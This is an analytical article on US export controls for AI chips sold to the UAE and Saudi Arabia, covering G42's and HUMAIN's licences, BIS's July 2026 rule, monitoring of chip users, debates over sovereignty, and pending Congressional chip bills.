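On 8 November 2026 HUMAIN signed two loans with a Saudi state infrastructure fund that give a fair idea of what it expects to build soon. One, for up to $293 million, pays for chips that will use about 25 megawatts of power. The other, for up to $373 million, pays for substations and power lines that could eventually serve a gigawatt. Nexithon Technologies interprets this as a bet that electricity will become scarcer than chips. Another, simpler reason to build the grid first is that HUMAIN does not need a chip licence from BIS to build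 substations.

HUMAIN's other large site, at Oxagon on the Red Sea, has also attracted foreign customers. HUMAIN and the Saudi developer DataVolt have begun building the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5 gigawatts there, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus* reports that Nebius, an Amsterdam-based cloud company, has signed a preliminary agreement to take up to half of that first phase.

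### Is it safe to sell chips to the Gulf?

Critics of the sales have some evidence about G42's past. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that US intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 technology had reached Huawei, and that China's military had used it to improve air-to-air missiles. The story cited two sources, according to Middle East Eye. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, acknowledged in *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025) that the report was unconfirmed, but still urged the US government to consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE and possibly revoking licences. The Commerce Department approved chip exports to G42 three weeks later.

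If the report is right, it should lower anyone's trust in G42, but it is not evidence that G42 has diverted AI chips. The technology was flight software, and the intelligence predates G42's 2023 understanding with BIS. Supporters of the sales can reasonably answer that the company had much less to lose in 2022 than it has now.

Supporters of the agreements have the better argument on smuggling. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, pointed out that an inspector could visit a data centre and count the server racks. Patel and colleagues agree that inspections are essential, because someone with physical access to a chip could fake the software signals that report its location. They also expect US companies to run most of the machines, or to rent them from G42. It would be hard to remove thousands of chips from a data centre that OpenAI was using without the company noticing.

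However, counting racks does not prevent rental to Chinese customers. The usual safeguard is to check customers' identities, but Patel and colleagues concede that such checks can fail. In their example, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC made most of the processor dies for Huawei's Ascend AI chips through orders from Sophgo, which they describe as a shell company.

G42 is piloting a stronger safeguard called the "Common Operating Picture". According to the UAE Embassy, it uses cryptography to track the work on G42's clusters and lets US partners check in real time who is using the chips. If it works, it would directly address the rental problem, but the embassy is an interested party. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, praised the system as a "voluntary framework", so G42 could presumably withdraw it unless a licence requires it.

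Another worry is that the Gulf will take data centres that companies would otherwise have built in the United States. CSIS warned against moving the US advantage offshore too quickly, but accepted that the US could also lose its lead if it runs short of power at home. The disagreement is over whether chips or electricity are scarcer. If US companies have more chips than they can power at home, a site in Abu Dhabi adds to what they can run, but if chips are the limit, every chip sent there leaves one fewer for use elsewhere. Patel and colleagues believe that power is the tighter constraint and that Gulf money will pay for more US construction. In May 2025 they counted only two G42 sites in the US, with 80 megawatts between them, against the 5 gigawatts planned in Abu Dhabi.

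Supporters also argue that if the US refuses to sell chips to the Gulf, Huawei will sell them instead. Patel and colleagues accept that Huawei had no chips to spare in 2025, but they want the US to sell early so that the Gulf is committed to American systems before Huawei catches up. That is a reasonable commercial strategy, but because Huawei had no chips to spare, Washington could have held out for stricter terms in 2025 without losing the sale.

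## The terms the US still sets, and whether AI built on them is sovereign

In July 2026 the US gave the UAE much better export terms, but only for recipients it had approved. BIS moved the country out of groups D:3 and D:4, which cover chemical and biological weapons and missile technology, and into the favoured group A:5. In the Federal Register, BIS cited among its reasons the UAE's role in Operation Epic Fury (the US campaign against Iran) and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States.

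Joining A:5 would normally have freed Emirati buyers from the licence requirement for AI chips. BIS kept the requirement for the UAE anyway and exempted a short list of recipients.

### Who can receive chips without a licence

The exemption applies only if the "ultimate consignee", the party that finally receives the chips, and every end user are approved. BIS approved the UAE's government agencies, G42 and its cloud business Core42, and eight US companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) and their subsidiaries. The rule doesn't limit how many chips they can import. Some of them can also use Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), a licence exception for other sensitive goods, including some military equipment.

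| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a licence? | Other goods under STA? |
|---|---|---|
| A ministry | Yes | Yes |
| A state-owned company | Only if BIS lists it by name | Only if BIS lists it by name |
| OpenAI's local subsidiary | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | Yes, until 6 April 2027 | No |
| An unlisted local firm taking servers from G42 | No | No |

A ministry has to be careful about who runs its servers, because its approval does not extend to contractors. If an unlisted contractor took delivery of the servers, it would probably count as the ultimate consignee, and the shipment would need a licence.

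The approval does not extend to state-owned companies either. Abu Dhabi's national oil company would need a licence for chips that Meta could bring into the same city without one. OpenAI's subsidiary is covered by its parent's approval, and under STA it could also import thermal cameras to guard its data centre. The law firm Steptoe points out that G42 could not import the cameras this way, because BIS approved it only for chips.

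If G42 passes servers to an unlisted local firm, that is an in-country transfer to a new end user, which needs a licence even if the servers move only a short distance. G42 could instead keep the servers and rent the firm time on them, which transfers no chips. Either way, the separate US restrictions on dangerous end uses and users would still apply, as they do to every approved entity.

An unlisted company can apply for an ordinary licence or ask BIS to add it to the list. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide on a listing, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The criteria are broad, covering US security and foreign policy interests and the applicant's compliance record. BIS also said it intends to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), by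 the law firm Morgan Lewis, says this statement authorises nothing by itself, so each MGX shipment still needs a review.

The US licence requirements for AI chips going to the UAE have two legal bases. For weaker chips, BIS wrote the UAE into the requirement by name. For the most powerful ones, it relies on the worldwide requirement left over from the diffusion rule, which it enforces in the UAE but not in most other A:5 countries. If Commerce deleted what remains of the diffusion rule, it would have to write a new requirement to keep controlling the most powerful chips going to the UAE. Morgan Lewis reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July that the administration no longer plans to replace the diffusion rule and is working on other rules.

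### G42's April deadline

BIS approved G42 and Core42 for only 270 days, and their approval expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. To stay approved, they must become "U.S. companies" by then or apply again. Allowing 30 days for a decision, they would need to apply by early March to avoid a gap.

BIS did not define "becoming a US company". It could mean moving G42's headquarters, since the rule describes the eight US companies as "U.S.-headquartered". It could also mean selling a majority of the shares, and G42 seems to be taking that possibility seriously. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* cites a Bloomberg report of 4 September 2026 that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option was to establish a new company in the United States. G42 had made no final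 decision and declined to comment on confidential discussions. It had announced no sale by early December.

G42 already has American shareholders, including Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake. The ownership condition Bloomberg described would put Americans in control of a company whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. G42 did not mention this condition when it publicly welcomed the July rule.

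If the approval lapsed, the chips already in Abu Dhabi could stay, but G42 would need a licence for new ones, which could complicate Stargate UAE. OpenAI and Oracle have approvals with no expiry date, but the exemption requires every recipient to be approved. A shipment in May 2027 would probably need a licence if G42 owned the servers that OpenAI used, but might not if Oracle owned them and rented the building from G42. So G42 has a commercial reason to let US companies own more of the machines, even if G42 itself is never sold.

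BIS can take US companies off the list too, so TNW overstates the appeal of American ownership when it says that ownership "converts a licence into a property right". The statute behind these rules exempts them from advance notice and public comment. BIS made the July rule effective immediately and could withdraw the benefits just as quickly. A sale would probably remove G42's April deadline, but US export law would still cover its chips.

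The July rule gave Saudi Arabia nothing similar, and no equivalent appears to have followed. HUMAIN still needs licences. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to be the template if Washington extends such treatment to other Gulf countries. HUMAIN might then face the same question about its nationality, which would be difficult for a company owned by the Saudi state's investment fund and oil company.

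### Independence, layer by layer

Research on compute sovereignty at the Oxford Internet Institute distinguishes between where a data centre is, which country's company runs it and which country's company supplied its chips. Stargate UAE is in the UAE, but American companies run it and supply its chips. G42, an Emirati company, runs its own clusters in the UAE on American chips. The terms of the Gulf agreements also show who holds a veto at each stage.

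G42 can buy Nvidia's newest chips without asking BIS until April. After that, it must get new approval or change its nationality. The UAE's ministries are better placed because their approval has no expiry date or cap. Under the July rule, the state could build a large government cluster as long as its own agencies received and used the chips. Such a cluster would have the strongest claim to being sovereign under the present terms, though BIS could still change them.

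Gulf AI projects also depend on American chip suppliers. G42 was looking for alternatives to Nvidia in 2025, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (2025), but those were American too. Buyers are exposed to changes at Nvidia itself, as when Jensen Huang briefly left in November 2026. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Hancock that he expected the company to honour its Gulf contracts, but with closer checks on end use and fewer big announcements. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute was less worried, because agreements between governments support the deals. Huang was back as chief executive by the time he appeared before the Senate on 3 December.

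OpenAI and Oracle will operate Stargate UAE. G42 operates its own clusters under a compliance system it calls the Regulated Technology Environment, which was approved under Commerce Department guidelines, according to AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*. US oversight may become closer. Jacob Helberg of the State Department told Congress in February 2026 that American policymakers would also be able to use G42's planned Common Operating Picture to check for breaches of export rules. This would let the US government check on G42's customers. After the two governments met in March, the department tied continued chip access to "demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

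G42 would keep a fifth of the UAE's reported annual quota, and about 40% of HUMAIN's latest Nvidia programme remains after the US customer's share. Even these shares would provide a large amount of computing power. Running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, the 35,000 GB300s in G42's November 2025 licence could take about 33 days to complete 10^26 operations, the threshold at which the diffusion rule controlled advanced models.

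The Gulf has trained its own models, but usually with foreign help. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B in 2023, after training it on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips in Amazon's cloud. The training took about 4 × 10^24 operations, or about 4% of the 10^26 threshold, by the usual estimate of 6 operations per parameter per token (180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion tokens). K2 Think, which an Abu Dhabi university and G42 released in 2025, started from a model by the Chinese company Alibaba and ran on chips from Cerebras, a US company. Saudi researchers built several versions of their Arabic model, ALLaM, on Meta's Llama 2.

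G42's chip allocation should make computing power less of an obstacle than it was for Falcon. Data and skilled researchers, which a US licence does not provide, may then matter more.

The US keeps some control over chips after they are delivered. A ministry that can import chips freely must still check whether it needs US permission before giving them to a state-owned company or sending them to Saudi Arabia. If the US withdrew its approval altogether, a working cluster would keep running but gradually become harder to repair and expand.

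### Does that count as sovereign?

TNW comes close to saying that the Gulf has gained little more than hosting the data centers. By its account, G42 removed Huawei's equipment and accepted monitoring, yet still received permission that expires. That description fits Stargate UAE, where American companies will run American chips, but is less fair to G42's own clusters, on which Emirati engineers can train their own models, and to the ministries, which need no new approval.

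Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, describes a more equal relationship. After the November 2025 approval, he said G42 would match in the US what it built in the UAE, "maintaining symmetry and trust at every layer". On this view, sovereignty depends on bargaining power, which the UAE gets from its energy and capital. Some evidence supports this view. In less than eight months, the UAE went from a licence for 35,000 chips to a rule with no numerical limit, and BIS mentioned Emirati investment in its reasons.

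The UAE says it is ahead of schedule on a pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the US, but the money has not been enough to get G42 permanent approval, and the company still has its April deadline. The July rule is also largely one-sided, since it gives the UAE no say over the American data centres that Emirati money is paying for.

The UAE's bargaining power may also depend on who governs in Washington. At a congressional hearing in February, Democrats raised a deal in which a firm with ties to G42's chairman bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, months before the chip approvals. Helberg denied that the deal had won the UAE technology the country could not otherwise have had, and TNW notes that nobody has found improper conduct. A later administration might be less generous, and it could change the list of approved entities without congressional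 approval.

The UAE government presents its obligations to Washington as a reason to trust it. The UAE Embassy describes "interlocking commitments" that reassure US regulators, including the UAE's decision in January 2026 to join Pax Silica, a State Department initiative on supply chains. Accepting such obligations is reasonable if the alternative is a few thousand older chips, and countries that buy American fighter jets also accept restrictions on their use. But Washington's requests have expanded from G42's equipment to its customers, and now perhaps to its ownership. If Americans bought a majority of G42, the UAE would have given up control of its national champion to secure chips for it.

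Microsoft and Nvidia lobbied against strict export rules by arguing that such rules would drive allies to China (The National, 2026). Buying Chinese chips instead of Nvidia's would not necessarily free a Gulf buyer from US law. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere could breach US export controls, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to make them. China could also impose its own conditions, and TNW reports that it has been considering export controls on its chips and models.

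Open models make the Gulf more independent in software, but they don't reduce BIS's power over hardware. Xiao called frontier open models "essential" when G42 joined an alliance to promote them (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*). Once G42 has downloaded a model's weights, no government can easily take them back, and G42 can adapt the model to Arabic or to government work without the developer's help. But it still needs chips to run the model, and it has no right to the next version. K2 Think depended on Alibaba's decision to publish its own model's weights.

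### What Congress could change

BIS wrote the July rule on its own authority, but Congress may soon set some terms by statute. Three chip bills are close to being added to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence law that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The plan was already public in July, when Beijing called it a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach all three. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), his was the last approval that congressional leaders needed, and they expected to release the text within days. Both chambers still have to pass the final version, and the president has to sign it.

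The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. The Gulf states are not its main target, and they could benefit if Nvidia had more chips to sell elsewhere.

As introduced, the Chip Security Act would require exporters to include a way to check a chip's location. For Gulf operators, some of the monitoring that is now negotiated would become a legal condition of buying American hardware. This might also help them, since a reliable location check would ease some of the fears about smuggling, though it would not show who was renting the chip's computing time.

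Congress can write the law that governs export licences, even though the executive branch issues them. Hancock quotes the objection that Congress therefore has limited direct power here, which is true of individual licences. The president could veto the whole defence act over the chip provisions, but that would damage him considerably politically. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggests that he may have to bargain.

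The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking equipment, but it could matter to the Gulf for longer. It would press allies such as the Netherlands to match US limits on selling that equipment to China. If it worked, Chinese companies would take longer to produce enough good AI chips for export, and Gulf governments would wait longer for a second supplier outside American control.
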